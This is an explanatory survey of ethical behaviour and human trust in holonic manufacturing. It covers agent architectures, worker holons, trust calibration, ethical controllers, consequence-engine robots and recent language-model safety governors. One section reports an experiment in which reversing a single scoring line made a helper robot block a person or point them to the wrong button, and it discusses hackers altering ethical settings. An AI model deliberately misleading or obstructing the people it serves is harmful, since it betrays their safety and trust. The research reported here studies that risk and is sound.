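# Ethical Behaviour and Human Trust in Holonic Manufacturing

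## Holons, the people beside them, and two questions

In holonic manufacturing, many small control programs run a factory together, instead of one central program issuing every command. Each represents a machine, a product, a customer's order or sometimes a worker, and together they decide who does what and when. A holon is one of these programs together with whatever physical thing it controls. Engineers have worked on the idea since about 1990, mainly to help factories cope with breakdowns and changing demand. Two questions about the people who work next to the machines came much later. How can designers make a holon behave ethically towards those people? And how can those people come to trust it as much as it deserves, and no more? The answers depend on how holons make decisions and what information about a person they take in when they do.

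### From Koestler to the factory

Arthur Koestler coined the word *holon* in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), a book about living things and societies. He joined the Greek *holos*, whole, to the ending of "proton", which suggests a particle. Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017), in *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, trace the idea to two observations. The first is that complex systems grow out of simple ones much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. Koestler took this from Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers. One builds watches from finished sub-assemblies and loses little work when a customer interrupts him, while the other adds one piece at a time and has to start again. The second observation is that nothing in nature is purely a whole or purely a part. A cell, for example, regulates itself and also serves an organ. Koestler called a hierarchy of such units a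 holarchy. Each unit controls its own parts, takes direction from the level above and coordinates with its neighbours.

Manufacturers turned to holons after computer-integrated manufacturing, the 1980s attempt to join automatic workstations into fully automated plants, gave disappointing results. Van Brussel and Valckenaers, two Belgian engineers, blame the workstations, which had not been designed to fit into a larger system. In Japan, Suda proposed in 1989 and 1990 that factories under constant change needed Koestler's holons. According to *Rationales for Holonic Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and McFarlane, 1999), an international feasibility programme set up in 1992 took holonic manufacturing as one of its six test cases, and by 1994 that test case had grown into a full project with over 30 academic and industrial partners from Australia, Canada, Europe, Japan and the United States.

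That research gave the field its working definitions. A holon is "an autonomous and co-operative building block of a manufacturing system", with a control part and, optionally, a physical part. Autonomy means that a holon can make its own plans and control how it carries them out. Cooperation means that several holons develop plans acceptable to all of them and carry them out. Autonomy comes in degrees, which Derigent, Cardin and Trentesaux (2020) make clearer in *Industry 4.0* than the early papers did. A designer sets how much freedom a holon has, and a higher-level holon can reduce it during production, for example by removing a machine due for maintenance from the list that other holons may choose from.

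The older alternatives have known weaknesses. A single central controller is simple, but everything stops when it fails. A strict hierarchy responds well until a middle layer breaks, because the controllers below it can do nothing without instructions. Sadik, Urban and Adel (2024), in *Worker-Robot Cooperation and Integration into the Manufacturing Workcell*, compare these designs and rate holonic control as very agile and robust, but less predictable than the others because of the negotiation it involves. A production planner may gladly accept that trade-off, but someone standing within reach of the robot might want to know more about it first.

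### One order, step by step

The best-known plan for such a factory is PROSA, short for Product-Resource-Order-Staff Architecture, which Van Brussel, Wyns, Valckenaers and colleagues (1998), in *Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems*, set out. A product holon stores the knowledge of how to make one type of product. A resource holon controls a machine, a vehicle or some other scarce thing. An order holon looks after one job from start to finish. Staff holons are optional advisers. (To say that a holon "decides" or "asks" is engineers' shorthand. Its program picks an option by some rule, or sends a message.)

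Van Brussel and Valckenaers describe a heat-treatment plant where baskets of metal parts travel automatically between furnaces, washing stations and cooling beds. Suppose the plant receives an order for steel gears that need case hardening and then tempering, with no long wait in between.

The system creates an order holon for the job. This holon stores the due date and the current state of the gears but no metallurgical information, so it queries the product holon, which returns every operation the recipe allows next, often several.

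The order holon then searches for a route by sending out a stream of small, short-lived programs. The Leuven engineers called them ants because the scheme copies the way ants find food. Each ant travels one possible route through a software model of the plant and sends a what-if query to every resource holon on the way, such as when the gears would leave a furnace, and at what quality, if they arrived at two o'clock. The furnace's holon answers from its own schedule of bookings.

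The ants report back, and the order holon ranks the routes by the job's priority, which may be the earliest finish for a rush order or meeting the due date accurately for an ordinary one. It adopts one route as its intention, and a second kind of ant books the slots. Bookings lapse unless the order holon keeps renewing them, much as a scent trail evaporates, so when an order changes its route, its old bookings expire.

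The furnace's holon also influences the schedule, because it sequences its own jobs and may apply rules about priority or batching. A full furnace costs almost the same to run as a half-empty one, so making the gears wait for other parts that need the same temperatures saves money but delays the order. In Bussmann and McFarlane's version of the process, the bargaining centres on this conflict: order holons demand properties such as high quality or high throughput, while resource holons try to maximise their utilisation.

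Shortly before the operation begins, the product holon supplies the exact settings. If the furnace breaks down, its holon withdraws and the order holon, whose ants have kept exploring, takes another route. A staff holon may circulate a schedule for the whole plant, but only as advice. Order holons depart from it if they find a significantly better route or the schedule has become unworkable. Once the job is complete, the order holon disappears.

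Each holon lacks information about the rest of the system and about the later effects of its own actions. Researchers call this limited view myopia. It was a serious problem in the first PROSA systems, where order holons steered products through the plant like cars on a road, with no overall coordination. The ants were the remedy. Some myopia has to remain, however, because the limited view also allows a holon to react fast, as Derigent and colleagues point out.

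They define emergent behaviour as a property that an observer sees at a higher level of the system and that no programmer put into the holons below. It can be welcome. In one kind of design, simulated forces of attraction and repulsion guide products towards machines. The products avoid a broken machine and return after its repair, although no product holon contains a rule about breakdowns. Emergent behaviour can also end in deadlock. Van Brussel and Valckenaers ran two autonomous wheelchairs towards each other through a corridor wide enough for one. Without coordination, both entered at almost the same moment and neither could get through, although neither was faulty and each one's plan was reasonable on its own. When a holon for the corridor assigned time slots, one wheelchair waited at the entrance until the other had passed.

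### How much of this exists

In 1999 Bussmann and McFarlane wrote of "slow and limited industrial take-up". Two decades later Derigent and colleagues cited industrial applications in car manufacturing, railway transport and the production of radioactive medicines. These are few for a field with so much theory, in which other publications had cited the original PROSA paper over 900 times by early 2019. Derigent and colleagues also report that the benefits of the approach are hard to demonstrate. One comparison, at a plant making "green" (uncured) tyres, found 4% higher productivity than under conventional control when machines broke down, but it covered only two chosen scenarios. Security was another gap, since the reference architectures left protection against intruders to whoever built the system.

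The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, put the number of industrial robots at work worldwide at about 4.66 million in 2024. That figure includes robots under every kind of control, so it gives an idea of how many machines people already work around, but not how many of those machines negotiate. Most of the evidence on holons and people therefore comes from prototypes, simulations and neighbouring fields.

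### Where the people are

Holonic manufacturing designs included people from early on, at least on paper. Christensen's general architecture of 1994 gave each holon one interface to other holons and another to humans. PROSA went further and counted personnel as resources, along with equipment and infrastructure. In such a system, a worker has a holon, just as a furnace does, and order holons book the worker's time through that holon.

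In *Ontology in Holonic Cooperative Manufacturing*, Sadik and Urban (2024) built a holon for a human worker in a cell where two workers and one cobot (a robot designed to share a workspace with people) assemble pumps and compressors. They had presented the same case in 2017 in *Towards a Complex Interaction Scenario in Worker-cobot Reconfigurable Collaborative Manufacturing*. The order holon sends a request to the robot's holon to fetch parts for three pumps, and another to the first worker's holon to have them assembled. Both holons confirm. The robot's holon sends a message when the first pump's parts are in place and another when it has delivered everything. The worker assembles the pumps and presses a button marked "done". The cobot was simulated in software, with a fixed time of two seconds for each product.

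In this design a worker's holon has three possible statuses (free, reserved while waiting for the first parts, and busy). None of them can express that the worker is tired, in pain or new to the job, so an order holon looking for capacity cannot distinguish a busy worker at the start of a shift from one at the end. Sadik and colleagues later used a real two-armed robot and a sensor that reads hand gestures, so that a worker could signal the end of a task with a swipe to the right. Their opening comparison of people and robots lists fatigue among the limits of human workers, but the task statuses in their system are waiting, in progress and done. It would be unfair to criticise prototypes built to test whether the messages work for this omission, but it does show that a system can give a worker a holon without taking the worker's condition or experience into account.

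More broadly, *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the "Magic Human"* (Trentesaux and Millot, 2016) accuses designers of intelligent factories of ignoring the operator while everything runs well, then crediting the operator with "magic capabilities" to fix whatever goes wrong. These designers assume that the operator is always in charge and always decides well in the time allowed, when a real operator often lacks the information to decide at all. Automation makes this worse, according to a related 2016 paper, *Human-machine cooperation to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems*, because people know less about what is running as processes become more autonomous, even when they may have to step in.

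Derigent and colleagues accept the criticism and argue that holonic systems are better placed than others to meet it. Designers of these systems already assume that no decision-maker has all the data. The systems are also open enough to accommodate solutions that a human improvises. And a designer can easily give each person a companion holon, a program that helps them understand the situation they face. These are sensible reasons for optimism, but they describe what the architecture permits, and it also permits Sadik and Urban's three statuses.

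In a short passage near the end of the same survey, Derigent and colleagues write that researchers will have to work on ethics, acceptability and trust as autonomous systems spread through industry. They name two urgent research topics: ensuring that a holon behaves ethically when it interacts with humans, and ensuring that humans can trust holons. The passage gives no method for either. The survey sorts twenty years of holonic designs by what each contributed to modern industry, and respect for humans, which it classes under sustainability, was one of the requirements the designs had hardly addressed.

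### What "ethical" and "trust" mean here

Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021), in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, define ethical behaviour for any industrial system that combines people, machines and software and makes its own decisions, which includes a holonic factory. Under their definition, such a system behaves ethically if its overall, emergent behaviour follows the ethical expectations of everyone who takes part in it or is affected by it.

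This definition applies to the factory as a whole, so it is not enough for each holon to behave well. It also depends on the expectations of stakeholders, and the worker, the manager and the customer waiting for the gears may want incompatible things. Trentesaux and Karnouskos say that the stakeholders need either a consensus or an order of precedence, with the law, for instance, standing above personal religious preferences. That helps where the law applies, but the law leaves open much of daily factory life, such as how fast is too fast at four in the afternoon. In those cases, a designer can use the definition to work out whom to ask, but not what to build.

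The standard reference on trust is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another human, will help achieve the person's goals in a situation marked by "uncertainty and vulnerability". Under this definition, trust is not involved if nothing is at stake or the outcome is certain.

They usefully distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is something a person does, such as leaving an autopilot switched on. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth. A worker who obeys a cobot's prompts all day is therefore relying on it, but may not trust it at all.

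Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of them. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In their example of undertrust, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The aim is therefore calibrated trust rather than more trust, and a campaign that only made workers feel better about their robots could do harm.

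Lee and See also measure trust by its specificity, meaning how closely it attaches to a particular part or function of a system. Specificity matters for holons because well-calibrated trust in a cobot's arm gives a worker little basis for judging the pace of the cobot's work. The worker can learn from experience that the arm stops on contact, but the pace depends on negotiations with order holons that the worker never sees and that may go differently tomorrow.

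### A tired worker and a late order

Trentesaux and Karnouskos list nine examples of ethical behaviour in a factory. In the third, a system eases a tired operator's work by adapting how a cobot cooperates with them, and it informs managers. Adding an order holon makes the case harder.

A woman has spent seven hours fitting housings with a cobot that hands her the parts. The cobot's sensors pick up slower movements and more fumbled grips, and its holon classes her as tired. An order holon with a deadline that evening is requesting every available slot. The cobot's holon can slow the supply of parts, which would ease the strain on her but probably make the order late. It can instead message her manager or continue at full pace.

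Every option has a drawback. Carrying on meets the customer's expectation but may injure the worker. If the cobot slows down, the order holon may book the lost capacity from the worker at the next bench, who is perhaps just as tired, and the first cobot's holon would have no record of that because its view is limited. Telling the manager seems sensible, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos include it in the ethical response, but the worker may disagree if the manager also decides whose contract to renew. The two questions conflict here because a cobot that serves the expectations of all the stakeholders will sometimes act against the goals of the worker beside it, and by Lee and See's definition she would then be right to trust it less.

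There is also the possibility that the reading is wrong and she is merely being careful with an awkward part.

Engineers and researchers have taken three broad views of where the right behaviour should come from. The first is that the cobot's own agent should work it out, for instance through an ethical controller, a software layer that checks possible actions against moral rules and predicted consequences. Here, the controller would weigh her strain against the late order. The second is that engineers should set and prove limits in advance, such as a maximum pace or force that no deadline can override, and let the cobot act freely within them. The third is that the cobot should never have faced the choice alone, because the people who organise the work should already have agreed with her and her colleagues on when the pace drops, who may learn that she is tired and who has the authority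 to move a deadline.

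## The view that each agent should weigh ethics itself

Trentesaux and Karnouskos argue for ethical agents using the example of a fire in an imagined plant. The plant's control system could locate every worker indoors and guide each of them to an exit, but its designers have programmed it only to sound an alarm. Trentesaux and Karnouskos ask whether it was ethical of the designers not to use technology that could save lives, and they clearly think it was not. If a system could help people in danger, leaving that help out is a design decision like any other, and the designers should have to justify it.

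Another argument for this view is that designers cannot specify the right response to every situation in advance, because they cannot foresee every situation in a factory where machines fail, people move about and the control programs themselves learn and negotiate. A holonic factory adds more situations because order holons keep changing their routes and bookings. A worker may face a mix of jobs, machines and deadlines that has never come up before, and someone or something has to choose a response on the spot. Trentesaux and Karnouskos doubt that it should always be a person. They consider handing control to a human in an emergency inefficient, except perhaps for a transitional period, because people react slowly, may have too little time and may misread the situation.

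A robot that stops whenever someone comes close is safe in the usual sense, but it would also stand still while that person walked into a pit. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) therefore argue in *Towards an Ethical Robot* that robots will need to be more than safe if people are to trust them. Trentesaux and Karnouskos likewise treat safety as a key element of machine ethics, to which designers should add altruism, privacy, politeness and accountability.

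Few people in industry have taken up this view. Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2020) write in *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineering teams often see ethical behaviour as an add-on. In *The emergence of ethics engineering in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Leitão and Karnouskos (2022) counted 3,815 publications on ethics in AI and related systems, of which only 68 dealt directly with industrial systems. They also describe industrial companies as pessimistic about autonomous systems and keener on controlling them strictly. Much of the experimental support for the view therefore comes from robotics laboratories.

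### Rules and consequences

Engineers who want to program ethics mostly draw on two families of ethical theory. Deontology judges an action by whether it obeys a fixed rule, such as "a robot cannot harm a human". Consequentialism judges an action by its results. For example, a robot might always choose the action that leads to the fewest casualties.

Rules make a system's decisions easy to explain, because an engineer can point to the rule it followed. This helps after an accident, when lawyers want to know who was responsible. But somebody has to supply a suitable rule for every situation and make sure that no two rules contradict each other. Rules can also leave decisions open without the people who wrote them noticing. Trentesaux and Karnouskos give the example of "emergency stop in case of fire" on a railway. A human driver knows not to stop on a high bridge or in a tunnel, where passengers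 could not easily get away, but an autonomous train has no driver to make that judgement.

A program that judges actions by their consequences can cope with situations that nobody listed, because it only has to predict the outcome of each available action and pick the best. But to find the best, it needs a number for every outcome. Somebody also has to decide whether it should look seconds, days or years ahead, which is the problem of myopia again. And the program may choose something that the public finds unacceptable or that experts cannot explain afterwards.

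In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield prefers consequentialist ethics because a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with deontological ethics. Ease of building is an odd reason to prefer a moral theory. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) finds a similar bias in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by numerical rewards. Because the rewards attach to outcomes, the method tends towards consequentialism by default. The paper proposes a separate module that reasons about what the agent ought to do. It also points out that there is no widely accepted ethical theory for engineers to implement.

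### The ethical controller, step by step

The ethical controller that Trentesaux and Karnouskos published in 2021 combines the two approaches so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. It monitors events and the state of the system, and a classifier sorts each pair of event and state, such as a fire alarm on a train in a tunnel.

If the situation is normal and carries no ethical risk, ordinary control continues, with a safety filter that caps commands such as speed.

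If the designers foresaw the situation and marked it as ethically risky, the controller applies deontological rules, mainly to satisfy the law. If the rules permit several actions, the controller simulates each on a digital twin and picks the one with the best consequences. If the rules yield no possible action, it uses simulation to find the option that limits the ethical risk most.

If the classifier does not recognise the situation, no rules apply, so the controller simulates each of the default behaviours that the designers stored and carries out the best one.

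Whenever the controller uses a simulation to decide, it records the decision and its context. The record may later serve as evidence. Designers can also use it to study an unrecognised case, write a proper response and update the classifier in every similar system. Trentesaux and Karnouskos want the controller to fall back on default behaviours as rarely as possible.

The controller has less freedom than one might infer from the argument about foresight. In an unrecognised situation, it still chooses from options that somebody wrote earlier. It ranks those options on the spot, and the quality of the ranking is limited by the quality of the digital twin.

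### Two simulated fires

Trentesaux and Karnouskos tried the idea on two fire scenarios, using simple digital twins that they built in NetLogo, a program for simulating many interacting agents. In the first, fire breaks out on an autonomous train with 90 passengers inside a tunnel. The designers have foreseen this and provided three rules about where to stop. In the second, two fires start at once in a plant with 37 workers. The designers had planned for only one fire, so the controller has to use its default behaviours.

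| Fire | Option simulated | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 90 passengers | Stop immediately | 63 | 27 |
| | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| | Stop 300 metres beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |
| Plant, 37 workers | Sound the alarm and open all doors | 28 | 9 |
| | Sound the alarm and send everyone to the west exit | 32 | 5 |
| | Sound the alarm and send everyone to the east exit | 12 | 25 |
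| | Sound the alarm and send everyone to the north exit | 21 | 16 |

The controller therefore stops the train at the end of the tunnel and sends the workers west. This saves 21 more passengers and four more workers than the usual responses.

Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn against taking these numbers literally, and the models are too rough for the difference between 84 and 83 passengers to be meaningful. Their fire model lacks realism, and the simulated people follow a few simple reflexes. A person counts as dead once the temperature around them passes a threshold, so the model has no injuries. It also leaves out deaths from smoke, one of the main dangers in a tunnel fire. In the simulated plant, every worker follows the advice, though real workers might not.

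A more basic problem is that the controller uses the same digital twin to choose an action and to score it. Since the usual response is always one of the options, the best-scoring option can never score below it, whatever fire model is used. The simulations illustrate how the controller works, but they cannot show that it would save anyone. Showing that would require letting the controller choose an action with its rough twin, then testing that action in a more realistic fire that the twin had not predicted exactly.

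In the plant simulation, good advice saves four more people than the plain alarm, but sending everyone east loses sixteen. A sensor that reported one of the fires in the wrong place could lead to the harmful advice instead of the good, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos mention faulty sensors as a danger. The range of advice is also rather narrow, since every piece sends all 37 workers to the same door and nobody simulated splitting them up.

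### From fires to fatigue

In both fires, the controller can easily count deaths. Almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better and that lives matter more than equipment. Most of the nine examples of ethical behaviour that Trentesaux and Karnouskos list for factories and similar systems are harder to quantify.

Four of them concern emergencies. The system raises the alarm when someone lies motionless on the floor, asks people nearby to help and gathers information for the medics. It advises people on the best way out. It guides firefighters to the wounded, and it halts a machine that may hurt someone and alerts an operator. In these cases, a designer could work out much of what the system should do by counting casualties, or at least likely injuries.

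The other five belong to more ordinary days:

- alert managers if a person's temperature rises above 39°C
- adapt a cobot's cooperation to ease a tired operator's work, and inform managers
- inform a team leader when a worker makes too many movements that strain the body
- control production so that temperature and noise stay within limits for well-being
- inform the security guard if at least two workers shout, run or fight

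It is not clear what the controller should maximise here. Making machines quieter may slow them down. A worker with a fever may need both to go home and to earn the day's pay. Two people running across the yard may be late for a bus. Trentesaux and Karnouskos admit that a measure of good outcomes is hard to define in more complex situations and that cultures may disagree about it. Four of these five behaviours also send information about a worker to someone in authority, which raises the same difficulty as telling the tired worker's manager.

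In the case of the tired worker with the late order, the event is her fumbling and the state includes the deadline. If the classifier labels the situation normal, the safety filter caps the cobot's speed and nothing else changes. If it labels the situation a known ethical risk, a rule like the one in the list applies. That rule does not specify how much to ease her work, so the controller would have to simulate several slower paces and compare them, although strain and lateness have no common unit. The comparison also depends on the time horizon, because the delay has its effect tonight and a damaged shoulder may take years to show. If the classifier does not recognise the situation, the result depends on which default behaviours someone happened to store.

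So the threshold at which the classifier labels her tired matters a great deal. An engineer probably set it months earlier, perhaps without thinking of it as a moral decision.

The digital twin would also need to predict how she will respond to help from a robot. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports experiments with a shared polishing task in which a high level of assistance helped people recover from fatigue but made them less aware of their surroundings. Researchers are now collecting better data on strain. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026) followed people through prefabricated construction tasks with and without an active robot, in working phases of ten six-minute cycles. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) describes a system that estimates mental workload from video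 of people assembling parts with a robot. Its ten volunteers came from a university, averaged 21.6 years old and had no extensive experience of the task. These studies are a reasonable start, but if a twin were built on an hour's work by students, its predictions about an experienced worker at the end of her shift would be guesses.

### Robots that simulate before they act

Physical robots were choosing actions by simulating their consequences years before the industrial controller appeared. Winfield and colleagues gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings while the normal control program runs. Their example involves a robot, a person and a hole in the ground. Each possible action gets a danger score for both the robot and the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. If the robot turns left or stands still, it is safe and scores 0, but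 the person falls in and scores 10. If it drives straight on, both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed before they reach the hole, and each scores 4. The robot picks the safest action for itself if the person is equally safe in every case, and otherwise the least dangerous action for the person. It therefore turns right, causing a minor collision that a normal safety rule would forbid.

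In the laboratory, a second robot stood in for the person. It drove straight towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that it could not detect. Every half second, the ethical robot's engine simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead. When the ethical robot was alone in the arena, it always steered round the hole. With one "person" present, it turned the other robot aside in every run by driving close enough to trigger that robot's collision avoidance.

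Then Winfield and colleagues added a second person at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of the two in about 58% and both in 9%. It rescued nobody in the remaining 14 or so. The predicted danger could be the same for both people, so the engine favoured neither, and the robot tried to reach both and arrived too late for either. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, calls this dithering. Even the successes depended a lot on chance, because small differences in starting time or position sometimes made the robot detect one person's danger first and rescue that person.

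A fixed rule for whom to help first, even an arbitrary one, would probably have saved someone nearly every time. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering reasons. This choice is defensible, and it exposes a limit of the method, since the simulator predicts what will happen to each person but does not determine whom to help first. A cobot's holon with two tired workers within reach would need the same rule.

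Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, ran a later version on humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. They added spoken orders, so the robot had to balance a person's safety, obedience and its own safety. They calculated the person's safety as 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the person's predicted final distance from the danger in metres. The value rises from near 0 to near 1 as the distance grows. Above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 centimetres, the person counts as safe, and the robot ranks its options by obedience and its own safety. At or below 0.75, only the person's safety matters.

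In four experiments the robot avoided danger when nothing else was at stake, walked into danger when ordered to, intercepted a person heading for danger, and disobeyed an order until it had intercepted the person. The evidence is thin. Only five trials are plotted for the first experiment, for example, and another robot again stood in for the person. The robot's model of that person assumed that they walk in a straight line, stop when the robot comes within half a metre and like to see their orders obeyed. Vanderelst and Winfield think the human model may be the hardest part to build. They chose the 10 and the 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. Arbitrary values are fine for a demonstration, but in a factory somebody would have to justify the number at which a person stops counting as safe.

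*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one proposal for checking such a robot's moral choices, an "ethical Turing test", which the machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match those of an ethicist. It also recounts how Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that software can formally verify. Verification can establish that the engine follows its rules, and the ethical Turing test addresses whether those rules are good, though the test works only where ethicists agree.

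### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), who have built ethical robots themselves, raise an objection to them in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. In their experiment, a humanoid robot helped a second robot, which stood in for a person, choose the correct one of two buttons on the floor. The helper predicted which button the second robot was walking towards. If it was the wrong one, the helper waved its arms and pointed to the other.

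Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that scores the outcomes. In one variant, the robot went to the correct button itself, whatever the person wanted, and sometimes blocked their way. In another, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the person was heading for the right one, and did nothing when the person was already making a mistake. They got this aggressive behaviour just by reversing the sign of the score, because a robot that can work out what is good for someone can also work out what is bad for them.

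They worry about dishonest manufacturers, about users or support engineers who choose harmful settings, and most of all about hackers. They say that encryption and checks against a secure server would help but would be unlikely to stop determined attackers. They conclude that the risks raise "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real robots where safety is critical.

One could object that any planning program has a goal that someone can reverse, and Vanderelst and Winfield accept that their result is "hardly surprising". But they argue that robots without explicit ethics are much harder to turn into weapons, whereas an ethical robot's behaviour depends on a small number of rules, which makes it an easy target. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore want ethical settings that neither users nor support engineers can reach. This conflicts with the 2021 controller, for which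 Trentesaux and Karnouskos want designers to learn from each new case and send updates to a whole fleet. The channel for these updates would be as useful to an intruder as to designers correcting mistakes.

The misuse does not require a hacker, either. *Design and Use of Human Operator Digital Twins in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* gives an example of how a process that seems to benefit the operator can end up serving negative purposes. The same could happen with the tired worker. Fatigue estimates that let the cobot slow down for her would also let a scheduler find out which workers can stand a faster pace. But removing the ethical controller would not remove this risk if the factory still estimated her fatigue for other reasons. The objection applies to any detailed model of a person, and it counts against ethical controllers because they need such a model to work.

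### What engineers have built since 2025

The experiments with small robots are in the past, and so, in a sense, is the 2021 controller, whose designers called for more realistic twins and further study. ANR's *CE10* lists a French research project, ETHICS4IF, in a national funding programme on the factory of the future. The project plans to produce prototype software and a guide to good practice for manufacturers. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) still treats highly autonomous industrial machines as a promising area for future research and suggests applying ethical lessons from self-driving cars. Engineers have been more active in other settings, and much of their recent work has returned to written rules.

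One reason for this view is that machines can now read rules written in plain language. In 2009 roboticists objected that nobody could program Asimov's laws of robotics because they are in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall this objection and reply that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have removed it. They give a model a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language, and ask whether an instruction to a robot would break it. Their program writes the rules from images of everyday scenes and hospital reports of injuries, then amends them after looking for cases where they go wrong. Amendment raised one constitution's agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the highest agreement for any constitution was 84.3%.

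A language model can apply "do not leave a hazard unattended" to a scene that no designer listed, which solves part of the problem of foresight. The classifier in the 2021 controller could not do this. Even with the best constitution, the model's judgments differed from people's in about one case in six. That figure is for models from early 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

Google DeepMind continued this line of work with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), which describes a robot system that reasons about safety before it acts, with simpler systems underneath for tasks such as collision avoidance. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents a harder set of tests, including one in which the model must identify the last moment in a video when someone could still have prevented an injury. According to *ARC* (2026), the models of autumn 2025 had three weaknesses: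 they judged written descriptions better than video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body, and small models that fit on a robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. The July 2026 release of Gemini Robotics 2 added a test for robots that act as agents. *ARC* objects that even a good score does not establish what a specific robot is permitted to do at a specific site.

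Speed is a further obstacle in factories. Industrial control depends on fixed cycle times and guaranteed response times, while agents built on large AI models are costly to run, give inconsistent answers and take an unpredictable time to respond, as *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) points out. Such an agent might well have time to consider whether a cobot should ease off for the next hour, but it would be a poor choice for deciding within a tenth of a second whether the arm should stop.

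A smaller model is faster but may be worse at the job. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a compact language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and used it to supervise a simulated robot arm. The governor calculates a risk score as 0.6 times the probability that the task is unsafe, plus 0.2 times the model's uncertainty, plus 0.2 times the variance of its predicted probabilities. Above a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. (The last two terms partly cancel, because one falls and the other rises as the model becomes more confident.)

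The model classified about 73% of the test cases correctly but missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as conservative, which is hard to reconcile with that many misses. During training, its error on unseen cases rose while its error on the training data fell, a sign that it was memorising examples. It also assesses a written description of the task rather than the scene itself, so it would not account for a worker's tiredness unless the description mentioned it.

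Hand-written rules were far more reliable. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule has a default followed by exceptions, and if several exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence. For example, if a patient is not exercising, the robot by default shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks what the patient would like. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

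De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the software gave the response its rules required in every one. Responses took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, although the time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses in much larger sets of rules. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. To assess the rules themselves, De Sanctis and colleagues consulted four academics who have published on rules of this type, but no patients.

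The format would suit the case of the tired worker rather well. A rule for her might be that the cobot slows the supply of parts when she shows signs of fatigue, unless she has asked to keep the pace, in which case it asks again in ten minutes, unless her grip is failing, in which case it pauses and offers a break. Anyone in the factory could read the rule and argue about it. But a manager could add an exception for late orders at the end, where it would override all the others.

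None of this settles what a robot should do when two people need help at once, the situation in which Winfield's robot dithered. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few direct attempts at this problem. In its example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Each has told the robot in advance, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much priority different needs deserve. The robot negotiates with itself by judging Alice's needs by Bob's values and Bob's by Alice's. Bob gave 5 to people with small children, 3 to people in urgent need and 4 to the elderly, so by his values Alice scores 8 to his 4 and comes first. If neither person's values favour the other, the robot falls back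 on a default such as first come, first served. In simulation it answered within 1.5 seconds.

The scheme is attractive because it replaces the engineer's preferences with those of the people affected, and its default prevents indecision. Two tired workers at neighbouring benches might well agree that the one with the injured wrist should get the slower pace. But they would have to tell the system about the injury, and Reichert and colleagues assume a cooperative setting in which users trust the robot. The scheme also covers only people who have stated their values, so someone in the factory would still have to decide how much a late order counts against a sore wrist.

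## The view that agents should be held within proven limits

Many engineers would rather not program a cobot to weigh a worker's sore wrist against a late order. They would make sure that it cannot seriously injure anyone, whatever commands its program issues, and leave the moral judgement to people. If an arm moves too slowly and gently to break a finger, the quality of its holon's decisions matters much less.

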